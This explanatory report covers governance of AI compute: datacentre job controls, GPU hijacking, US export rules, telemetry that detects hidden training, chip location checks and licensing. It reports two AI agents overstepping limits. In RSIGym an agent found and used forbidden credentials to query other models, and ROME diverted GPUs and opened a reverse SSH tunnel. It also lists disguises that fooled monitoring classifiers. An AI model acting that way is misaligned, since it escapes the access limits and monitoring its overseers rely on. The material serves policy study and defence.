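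The opposing worry is that people will rely on the protection for things it can't do, as has already happened with trusted execution. Chuang and colleagues describe cryptocurrency networks that let anyone with a valid attestation report join from any location, so that users wouldn't have to trust the operators. Yet the processor vendors had excluded attacks by anyone with physical access from the protection they promised. Defenders of these systems argued that physical attacks needed expensive equipment and a laboratory. One affected service, BuilderNet, handled millions of dollars in transactions a month.

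The case for deterrence is good for training but weak for running a finished model, which may need only one GPU. Even for training, deterrence works only if inspectors visit and no single flaw works on every chip. A government could reasonably add enclosures to a cluster it already inspects. Relying on those enclosures to sell the same cluster to a buyer it distrusts would be much riskier.

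## Who can submit work to a datacentre GPU

People can usually misuse a datacentre GPU without opening it, by sending it a job over the network as legitimate users do. The job normally passes through an account system, a scheduler and perhaps a check on its software, and the operator can refuse it at any of these points. The GPU runs whatever gets through, so most existing control over what it runs lies in the systems around it.

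### From login to log

Every job belongs to an account, and the operator decides how much proof of identity to demand before opening one. A cloud provider that sells GPUs by the hour may ask only for an email address and a payment card, which lets customers start within minutes but also lets in anyone with a stolen card. Checking company documents and phoning the customer takes days, and makes more sense for a provider that rents out hundreds of GPUs at a time.

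The operator also chooses how users log in. A person can use a password and a security key, but an automated program usually needs an access key, a long string of characters stored on a machine. A key that never expires saves work, but a thief who copies it can keep using it. Keys that expire after an hour limit the damage but require extra software to renew them. The system records a login with a stolen key as valid, so the signs of theft are indirect. For example, an account that has only ever stored files might suddenly request GPUs, or the customer might notice the bill.

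The scheduler then matches jobs with free GPUs. Research clusters often use a program called Slurm, while many companies use Kubernetes. A request typically gives the account, the number of GPUs, the time needed and the program to start. The operator can cap each account, reserve GPUs for one team or require a manager's approval for large jobs. Tight caps limit what a stolen account can do. A cap of eight GPUs, for example, would block a large training run but still let someone run a finished model on a single GPU. Reserved GPUs sit idle when their team has nothing to run.

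A scheduler can reject only the jobs submitted to it. If users can log in to a GPU server directly, they can start a program there without going through the scheduler. An operator can spot this by looking for GPUs that are busy when the scheduler has no job assigned to them.

Most AI jobs arrive in a container, which packages a program with the files it needs. An operator can accept any container, only those stored in its own registry, or only those with a signature it trusts. Accepting any container suits a cloud whose customers bring their own software, while requiring signatures suits a company that runs a few services and rarely changes them. In Kubernetes, a component called an admission controller can check a container against the operator's rule before it starts.

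How well the check works depends on its settings. If a request names a container by a label such as "latest", someone can later attach that label to a different container. A hash always identifies the same one. The operator must also decide what happens when the checking service fails. Refusing every new container could keep a hospital's system from restarting during an outage, but accepting them all lets unapproved containers run until someone repairs the service. Operators often exempt the cluster's own maintenance software so that a faulty rule can't lock them out, but an intruder who can add a container to the exempt group avoids the check. To find these gaps, the operator has to compare the hashes of the running containers with the approved list, because a count of refused containers doesn't include those that got through.

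Network rules affect which models can run, because weights that aren't already in the cluster have to be brought in from outside. Researchers like open internet access because they can install software and download data without asking permission. If the operator allows only listed addresses, someone has to maintain the list and keep local copies of whatever the researchers need. Many organisations filter incoming connections much more strictly than outgoing ones, which does little to stop a program already inside the cluster from downloading a model. Unauthorised downloads show up as unexplained traffic, but only if someone records outgoing connections.

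Logs let an operator trace a job afterwards, though they don't stop it from running. A useful record links the account to the container's hash, the GPUs, the files it opened and its network connections. Detailed logs also expose what customers do, so a cloud provider may promise to record less. If the cluster's administrators can edit the logs, so can an intruder with an administrator's account, and a gap in the logs may be the only evidence left. Sending copies to a system that those administrators don't control makes tampering harder. Operators can also try to recognise workloads from a GPU's power and memory use.

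### Sharing a GPU between tenants

Many jobs don't need a whole GPU, and an operator can save money by letting several tenants share one.

| Arrangement | What each tenant gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole GPU | All its memory and processors | Small jobs waste capacity |
| Hardware partition | A fixed share of the memory and processors | Tenants still depend on the same driver and server |
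| Time-slicing | Turns on the whole GPU | No reserved memory, and one tenant's fault can end another's work |

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature can divide an H100 into up to seven hardware partitions. Each has its own path to its own section of memory, so a tenant who overloads one partition has little effect on the others. Time-slicing is cheaper, works on more cards and is reasonable for colleagues who trust each other. Each program has separate memory addresses, but one program can fill the memory that another needs.

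Isolation between tenants depends on the server as well as on how the GPU is shared. Containers on a server share its operating system, whereas each virtual machine has its own. A tenant who escapes from a container may therefore reach every other container on that server, even if each has a whole GPU. Lin and colleagues took over a host through a workstation card's memory, which shows that the GPU itself can be the means of escape. Separate servers are the safest and most expensive choice for tenants who have strong reasons to distrust each other. Crashes and sudden slowdowns can reveal poor isolation, but a tenant who reads another's data may leave no sign.

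Partitions protect tenants from each other but do not restrict which models they run. An 80-gigabyte H100 can be split into seven partitions with about 10 gigabytes of memory each, more than enough for the hobbyist's eight-billion-weight model when compressed to 4 gigabytes.

### A cluster that accepts only approved work

The hospital with three approved models could enforce its list across a whole cluster. Suppose the cluster runs only containers that the hospital's security team has signed. The weights are in read-only storage, and a loader in each container checks their hashes before copying them to the GPU. Jobs can't connect to the internet, and staff can't log in to the GPU servers. This setup would help in some of the four cases from the opening section and make no difference in others.

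| Case | Does the cluster stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder uses the company's GPUs | Usually | A stolen staff account can start only approved containers |
| A tenant breaks a cloud's rules | Yes, if the cloud adopts the same design | Tenants can no longer bring their own software |
| Someone runs stolen weights on their own card | No | The work never reaches the cluster |
| An owner runs a model that a law forbids | No | The owner decides what is on the list |

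An administrator can bypass all of these controls. Depending on how the hospital divides the work, one person might be able to sign a new container, add a fourth hash to the list, exempt a job from the check or start a program directly on a server. An intruder with that person's account could do the same. The hospital could require two people to approve each change and keep the signing key outside the cluster, but urgent repairs would have to wait for a second person, and somebody would still have physical access to the servers.

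An approved container can also load an unauthorised model. Many organisations run language models with a general-purpose program such as vLLM, which takes the name of a model as a setting. The signature covers the program, but the setting usually comes with the request to start the container. If the loader doesn't check hashes and the network is open, an employee can change the setting, and the same signed container will download and run another model. A container that lets researchers run their own code is even harder to control, because they can write a loader without a check and bring in weights disguised as ordinary data.

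A similar gap arose in *RSIGym* (2026), an environment in which AI agents try to improve other models. One agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, was allowed to use only Opus 5 as a teacher, through a service that counted against its budget. But its container also held the credentials for running the agent itself, and the researchers paid for that use separately. Soon after starting, the agent found the credentials and wrote scripts to check whether using them changed its balance. It then sent requests to about 14 models. A separate monitoring agent reported this, and the researchers stopped the run after 15 successful requests, worth about $0.06. A check on the container's signature would not have detected the agent's misuse of the credentials.

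The hospital's design therefore depends on the network rule and the hash check as much as on signatures. If a university whose researchers write new code every day copied the design, it would have to refuse much of their work or accept code that nobody has reviewed.

### How attackers have taken over GPUs

Criminals who hijack computing power have mostly used unsecured cluster software and stolen passwords or keys. Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many machines, is a well-known example. It accepted jobs without a login because its developer, Anyscale, expected customers to run it inside a protected network, but many left it reachable from the internet. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that it had found hundreds of compromised clusters and that attackers had been exploiting the missing login for about seven months. The attackers mined cryptocurrency and stole passwords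 and keys. In November 2025 Oligo reported a second campaign and said that more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, though many of these may have had no GPU and may not have been compromised.

Stolen cloud credentials let criminals start machines at the victim's expense. Amazon described a campaign in late 2025 in which attackers with customers' credentials had cryptocurrency-mining programs running within 10 minutes of getting in. Other attackers use AI models that the cloud already hosts instead of starting their own machines. The security company Sysdig, which named this "LLMjacking" in 2024, estimated that it could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. The estimate assumes that the thief uses as much as the account allows, so a typical loss is probably smaller.

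Flaws in the software that runs containers are potentially more serious, because they break the isolation between tenants. In 2024 and 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. With these flaws, a malicious container could take control of the server and reach other customers' data and models. Wiz estimated that the 2025 flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. Wiz's findings were demonstrations rather than actual thefts, and NVIDIA released fixes. On a cluster that accepts only signed containers, an attacker would first have to get a malicious one signed.

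The case of ROME, the Alibaba-affiliated research agent, was different because the agent was already running with permission on the GPUs it diverted. According to *Let It Flow*, the firewall that raised the alarm also flagged attempts to reach the internal network, and the team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred over several training runs, and the team found that the firewall's timestamps matched episodes in its training records in which the agent was using tools and running code.

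The agent had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that lets an outside computer get in. Rules that block only incoming connections don't stop such a tunnel. Checks on accounts, jobs and containers wouldn't have helped either, because the agent was part of an approved job. The team's account is evidence that an agent misused GPUs during training, but the team doesn't state how many GPUs the agent diverted, for how long or how much it mined.

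As of December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of an AI system copying itself to stolen GPUs outside an experiment. ROME misused GPUs it already had, and its developers don't report that it copied its weights elsewhere. Guan and colleagues tested their self-spreading malware on an isolated network.

### What US rules ask about customers

For years the United States controlled exports of advanced chips but not their rental. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity was not an export and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could therefore rent one in another country.

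The Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers when they open an account and while they keep it. Providers would have needed a formal programme that met minimum standards for documents and procedures. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

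A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas datacentre if the exporter knows that the datacentre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule therefore does not cover most cloud customers.

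BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, its measure of a chip's computing power. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Sites that operate as a single pool are counted together, so a Chinese company that rented 400 H100s at each of two such datacentres would exceed the threshold.

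Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters must obtain information about how a datacentre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the datacentre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the prohibited use. This gives the datacentre a strong reason to keep good records, since a supplier may otherwise refuse to sell to it.

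Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that a licence is also needed if, after delivery, a datacentre starts providing more than the threshold to the listed companies, even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original export. A datacentre that already provided this much before the rule appeared has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), overseas datacentres run by American companies are not exempt.

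These checks mainly cover the customer and the amount of computing power, and only to a limited extent the work itself. A datacentre doesn't need a licence to provide computing power exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement. This exception excludes systems that generate new content. The rule also covers a permitted customer that trains models for a company in a listed country. A provider may struggle to verify either kind of use, especially if the customer works in confidential mode, and will probably have to rely on contracts and the customer's statements.

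The threshold makes sense for a rule about training advanced models, but a customer in a listed country can stay far below it and still run an open-weight model. WilmerHale considers the threshold low and notes that an earlier rule, which the government never enforced, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is the kind of provider the government had in mind. The Associated Press reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) that the company rented computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, and that US authorities suspected it of diverting chips to China. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that on 23 November Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them.

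BIS may lack the legal power to enforce all of the new rule. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had earlier urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. The act would let BIS require licences for remote access and punish violations. The House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but it still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature. If it doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

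NVIDIA says it is implementing the BIS rule and supports a law that would give it explicit authority, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Congress may also act through a different bill, the AI Overwatch Act. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to add the act to the annual defence bill. The act has its own provisions to keep Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas datacentres, but Congress had not yet voted on the final defence bill.

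## Monitoring what runs and where the chip is

The new BIS rule depends partly on what kind of work a datacentre does for its customers and how much computing power they use. Officials who don't want to rely on customers' statements need other ways to identify a GPU, locate it and find out what kind of work it is doing. Methods exist for all three, but they don't identify which AI model is running.

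### Telling training from other work

A GPU measures its own power draw, temperature, clock speeds and memory use, mainly so that its owner can spot faults and wasted capacity. On NVIDIA cards, a program on the host can read these measurements, called telemetry, through the standard NVML library without slowing the GPU down. Telemetry contains no weights, text or file names, so customers may accept it more readily than an inspection of their data.

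Different kinds of GPU work still leave different patterns. To run a model, a GPU does a forward pass, which sends numbers through the layers to get an output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. An optimiser update then changes the weights, and the cycle repeats many times. Training uses about three times as much energy as running the model on the same number of tokens.

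*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) recorded these patterns in 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop card with 6 gigabytes of memory to the B200. The runs included training, chatbots, image generators, scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, the study took nine readings, including power draw, temperature and traffic to and from the host computer.

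They then built a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, from 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a 30-second stretch of readings, such as whether the power rises and falls regularly, and its result counts as a vote for a category. The classifier separated training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy. It correctly identified 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the rest as training.

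Even that error rate would produce many false alarms in a large datacentre. Suppose a regulator monitors 10,000 GPUs, of which 100 are secretly training a model. The classifier would flag about 99 of those, but also about 300 of the other 9,900, so three-quarters of its alarms would be false. Monitoring for several hours would help, though perhaps not much, because the classifier may misclassify the same unusual program every time.

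The method works well on new hardware if the classifier has been trained on enough kinds of GPU. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, accuracy was at least 99.4%. A classifier trained on a single gaming card often did worse than a coin toss on datacentre GPUs.

### Disguised training and forged readings

A developer breaking a rule on training would try to hide it. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new ways to disguise training, then retrained the classifier to catch them. The last column below shows how often the retrained classifier caught a disguise that was missing from its examples, which makes it the best guide to a real inspection.

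| Round | How the training was disguised | Caught by the previous classifier | Caught after retraining on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Varying how busy the GPU was | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other programs | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference (running a finished model) | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combining earlier disguises | 83–100% | 98–100% |
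| 4, several GPUs | Spreading the training across GPUs | 71–100% | 100% |
| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier itself | 6–100% | 43–87% |

In the fifth round, one disguise used a copy of the classifier to check the readings as they came in, and paused the training whenever the readings began to look suspicious. Such tactics at first escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After the researchers added examples of a disguise, the classifier caught it every time. On average it caught 92.2% of the disguises it hadn't seen, or 95.2% excluding those that exploited knowledge of the classifier.

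Training on several GPUs was easier to detect because the GPUs exchange data in distinctive patterns. This is encouraging for rules aimed at the largest developers, although the biggest test used only eight GPUs. Training was hardest to detect when it used low-rank adaptation, which trains small extra matrices, and was mixed with a lot of inference. People often use low-rank adaptation to modify open-weight models, so the training that turns an approved model into an unapproved one may be the hardest to detect.

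These results also depend on the readings being genuine. Software on the host collects them, so an operator could invent them or replay readings recorded during permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari say a working system would need GPUs that protect the readings from tampering and sign them before they leave the chip. The monitoring program would need protection too, or the operator could replace it with one that labels everything as inference. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, by Saleh K. (2026), notes that current GPUs offer little telemetry that an outsider can trust.

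A cloud provider is better placed to monitor its tenants because it controls the host. But when a tenant rents a whole GPU through a virtual machine, the driver that supplies the readings usually runs inside that virtual machine, so the provider would need measurements from outside it.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, took such measurements with a current probe clamped around the power cables of an H200, at 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models, which they both trained and ran, and of 25 other workloads. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that weren't in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the optimiser update, when the GPU spends most of its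 time moving data to and from memory.

The researchers also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%. The classifier detected three of them at least 99% of the time without having been trained on them. It detected the fourth, low-rank adaptation mixed with inference, only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the power dip raised this to at least 98%, but the researchers designed the rule for this disguise, so a new disguise might still go undetected.

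The probe makes forgery harder because the operator has to change the work itself, not just the reported numbers. However, it would be awkward to use on a large scale because inspectors would need access to the hardware and probably a permanent presence on site, and the probe would need protection from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one GPU. Accuracy hardly fell when they kept only one reading in 256, so a much slower sensor might be enough.

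Saleh K. explores what an inspector could do without trusted telemetry or a trusted GPU. The inspector would measure how long calculations and memory operations take, since other work on the GPU changes those times. This can indicate that a GPU is busy, but it reveals even less about what the work is for.

### Why this doesn't identify a model

Even if a regulator has trustworthy telemetry and a classifier correctly reports that a GPU is running inference, power draw and memory use may not reveal which model is running. A hospital's model for patient notes and a criminal's model for phishing emails would have almost identical readings if both were fine-tuned from the same parent model.

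The amount of memory in use gives only a rough idea of a model's size. Sixteen gigabytes could hold eight billion weights at two bytes each or 32 billion weights at four bits each. Some programs also reserve most of a card's memory, whatever the size of the model.

More detailed measurements can narrow down what a chip is running. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system called WAVE, which used 24 internal counters to sort inference work into model families with 87–93% accuracy. Collecting the counter data made the work take 13 to 54 times as long, which is too slow for routine use in a busy datacentre. Identifying the family also doesn't identify the exact model, because a family can contain thousands of fine-tuned models.

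According to Gargiulo and Kulp, earlier laboratory attacks recovered the structure of neural networks, and even their weights, from physical signals such as magnetic fields. If a regulator could do this routinely, telemetry would no longer offer the privacy that makes it attractive. The regulator would also still face the problem of matching altered weights to a forbidden model.

Classification is therefore much more useful for enforcing a rule about training than a ban on running a particular model. Someone running a banned model does not need to disguise the work, because it already looks like permitted inference.

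### Which chip is it?

Telemetry is also useless as evidence if an operator can attribute it to the wrong GPU. Attestation can identify individual recent NVIDIA datacentre GPUs using the unique secret key in each chip. An inspector with a register of the chips a company bought could request a signed report from each one and see which are missing.

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced an optional service for datacentre operators, later named Fleet Intelligence, that does some of this monitoring. The customer installs an agent, a small program on each server that sends telemetry to an online service. A dashboard shows the customer's GPUs, how busy they are, their power use and any errors. NVIDIA said that the software could read this information but not change a GPU's settings, and that NVIDIA's GPUs had no hardware tracking technology or kill switches.

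The service is now generally available and free to owners, operators and cloud tenants. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code, so customers can check what it sends. Fleet Intelligence can also run an integrity check, daily or on demand, in which NVIDIA's attestation service passes or fails each GPU's signed report.

Fleet Intelligence supports three generations of datacentre GPU (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin) but offers the integrity check only on the last two. An operator can therefore list its Hopper chips, such as H100s and H200s, on the dashboard without the check's evidence that they are genuine and unaltered. For all three generations, the service reports how busy a GPU is but not which AI model it is running.

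On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) reports that AI cloud providers outside the United States must use it to verify the location and authenticity of their chips for export audits. The requirement covers specialist AI clouds, so it may not apply to every company that owns NVIDIA GPUs abroad. NVIDIA also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News.

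NVIDIA says that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as one leading developer might use for a single training run. By comparison, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, though such estimates are very uncertain because investigators know only about the smuggling they have detected.

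On the day of NVIDIA's announcement, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said that it had shipped servers with Blackwell chips, reportedly found in Shanghai, to a customer in Malaysia a year earlier. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* describes the case and cites a TechCrunch report that Fleet Intelligence can't find smuggled chips by itself. Whoever receives a smuggled server has no reason to install the tool's agent. The best evidence would be a gap in the Malaysian customer's records, which somebody would have to look for.

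The same TechCrunch report says that the tool doesn't provide data directly to NVIDIA. This seems to conflict with NVIDIA's description, in which the agent sends telemetry to a cloud service that NVIDIA manages. The claim may be about which NVIDIA staff can see a customer's data. A regulator relying on the tool should find out who has access, because a gap in the records won't help the regulator if only the customer can see it.

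Someone with physical access might also extract a chip's key and use it to impersonate the chip. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying GPUs by small physical differences in their hardware instead. In small tests, the method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. A regulator would need it to work on hundreds of thousands of chips as they age and change temperature, which is much harder.

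### Measuring distance by delay

A signed report identifies a chip but doesn't show where it is. According to NVIDIA's public description, the Fleet Intelligence dashboard groups GPUs by the physical or cloud location in which the customer enrolled them, so the grouping alone shows only what the customer declared. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that an NVIDIA official described a feature that would estimate a chip's location from communication delays. An auditor should ask whether the location on the screen was declared by the customer or estimated from delays.

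Satellite navigation is a poor alternative. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often can't get through a datacentre's walls and that an operator could fake them. Delay is harder to fake because no signal can travel faster than light.

The method uses a landmark, a trusted server at a known location, which sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and stops the clock. Because the number is random, the operator can't prepare the answer in advance.

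If the signal's round trip takes time *t*, the chip can be at most *c* × *t* / 2 away, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply after one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres of the landmark. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, which reduces the limit to about 100 kilometres if the signal used fibre all the way.

| Round trip | Maximum distance at the speed of light | Maximum distance in fibre |
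|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | 500 km |
| 12 milliseconds | 1,800 km | 1,200 km |
| 25 milliseconds | 3,750 km | 2,500 km |

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* uses the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, a reply in under 25 milliseconds rules out Shanghai, which is about 3,750 kilometres away. Ruling out the Chinese island of Hainan, only about 1,900 kilometres away, requires a reply within about 12 milliseconds. A five-millisecond reply excludes both, but the chip could still be in Singapore, some 300 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur. This is often good enough for export controls, because the main question is whether a chip has reached a forbidden country.

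A cautious regulator would use the light-speed column. Radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light, so an operator with a private radio link could beat a limit that assumed fibre.

### Errors, relays and silence

Delays from indirect routes and busy equipment can make a chip look further away than it is, but never closer, so the landmark can repeat the test and keep the shortest time. A slow reply means the chip may have moved, but doesn't prove it. A datacentre with poor connections might need another landmark nearby or a visit from an inspector.

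The time the chip takes to sign also increases the maximum distance. If signing took 9 milliseconds, as in the Sentry experiments, it would add 1,350 kilometres. The landmark could subtract a typical signing time, but a chip that signed faster than that could be further away than it appeared.

A smuggler who lacks the chip's key can't hide its move by relaying the message. A computer in Kuala Lumpur could receive the random number, but it would have to forward it to the chip in Shanghai for a signature, and the reply would arrive too late. If the smuggler had extracted the key, the computer in Kuala Lumpur could sign the number itself, and the chip would appear never to have left. TEE.fail showed that a key can be extracted from an Intel processor, but didn't show this for an NVIDIA GPU.

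A test also locates only the chip that signs, which isn't necessarily the one doing the work. An operator could keep a registered GPU in the right place to answer landmarks while running the work elsewhere, similar to TEE.fail's use of a borrowed GPU report. To catch missing chips, the regulator would have to test every chip on its register.

A chip that stays offline can't respond to a delay test. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warns that these tests reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A chip may also stop responding because of a repair, a network fault or a customer's security rules. IAPS suggests using delay tests to find anomalies and following up with video or a visit. A smuggler can disconnect the chip, but the buyer on record then has to explain where it went.

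The tests should be cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That would be less than $10 per GPU if spread over the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence already covers. Investigating the chips that fail would probably cost much more.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared these tests with other methods in a study published in September 2026. CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner in an interview that a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay tests met all four criteria. Inspections by post or video, inventory software and other ways of locating chips, including GPS, fell short on security, and some had other weaknesses.

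CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and delay tests caught at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every one. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions. Feldgoise says that delay tests still have serious limitations and recommends keeping inspections for follow-up.

Fleet Intelligence could meet CSET's standard if it measures delays securely. But if it only records the chip locations that customers report, it is the kind of inventory software that CSET rejected.

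### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a writer with no legal background, quotes the committee's text of the act. That text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the act becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify, "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law, whether the chip has been illegally diverted. This wording appears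 to exclude chips that are already abroad and stay with their owners.

The mechanism can take several forms, including software, firmware, hardware or physical security. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, lists inspections, sworn statements from companies and delay tests among the options. Commerce would choose between them, so the act could be much stronger or weaker than its name suggests. A sworn statement, for example, makes a lie easier to prosecute but doesn't help to discover it.

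Rehman criticises the text for describing inspections as "periodic" when it should require them at random or at very short notice. With enough warning, a company that had sold some of its chips could borrow others to fill the racks. The inspector could catch this by getting a signed report from each chip and comparing it with the register.

The act is about locating chips, and its drafters have avoided measures that would stop chips from working. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found no language in the 2025 draft suggesting mandatory kill switches. The draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and left more intrusive measures, such as telemetry and slowing chips down, to a later feasibility study. It also explicitly excluded consumer hardware, such as gaming cards.

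In early December 2026, negotiators on the annual defence bill had not yet released the act's final wording. Supporters had attached the act to the Senate's version of the bill, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval negotiators needed to include it in the final bill. Eastland reports, citing unnamed sources, that the act had changed very little. Congress still had to pass the whole bill.

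Eastland describes the act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the final text allows inventory monitoring alone, a company could comply with the kind of tool CSET found too insecure.

### Industry's objections

Chip companies have argued that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the act's requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable, according to Infobae. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act and plans to propose operating licences for chips next year, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply, though they never put it in writing. NVIDIA did not confirm this.

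The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, points out that NVIDIA has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already work on H100s. Trade associations want proof that the checks work globally before the law applies. The fund replies that nobody can prove this without first deploying the checks widely. NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence weakens the industry's case further, although running a tool on 100,000 GPUs whose owners cooperate is an easier test than using one against smugglers.

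Another objection is that governments or criminals could use a tracking feature to get into a datacentre. TRT World reports that China's cybersecurity regulator questioned NVIDIA about possible back doors, which the company denies. A delay test needs only a signature and a network connection, so it doesn't have to give anyone control of the GPU. But the agent that handles the request is one more program to keep secure, and foreign customers may distrust any tool that reports to an American company.

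NVIDIA also disputes the need for tracking. In October it told MIT Technology Review that the authorities and journalists had found an insignificant amount of diversion compared with the computing power China already has. That comparison includes only detected cases, whereas the estimate of 450,000 chips is meant to include undetected ones too. If that estimate is roughly right, delay tests would be easy to justify at a few dollars per chip. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) raises a separate concern that putting the act into the defence bill has limited debate about it.

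Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises an objection that more accurate location measurements wouldn't resolve. In its example, a GPU in Singapore could be providing cloud services for an American company or training models in a cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases. Telemetry might distinguish training from cloud services, and the remote-access rule requires information about the customers. Location also doesn't show whether the GPU is running an approved model or a stolen one.

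## Designs for chips that refuse unlicensed work

A delay test can show that a chip has left Malaysia, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. Several researchers want future chips to stop, or slow drastically, unless an authority keeps renewing their permission to run. Most of these designs limit how much computing a chip does or how many chips work together. An unauthorised model that needs little computing could stay within those limits, so a design may also need to recognise the model to block it.

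### How an offline licence works

The most detailed proposals concern offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, described the idea in January 2024. In the same month, CNAS (2024) proposed similar operating licences that a manufacturer or regulator would renew periodically. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that some existing chips might be able to run after a firmware update.

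In Petrie's design, a licence is a small file that contains a serial number, the identity of one chip and a quota for that chip. The quota is measured in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Every AI chip can count them, and they correspond closely to time in use. Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles per second, so the licence would last just under a week.

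1. The owner sends the chip's identity to the regulator. An email would do, so the chip never has to be online.
2. The regulator decides whether this owner may use the chip, signs a licence with its secret key and returns it.
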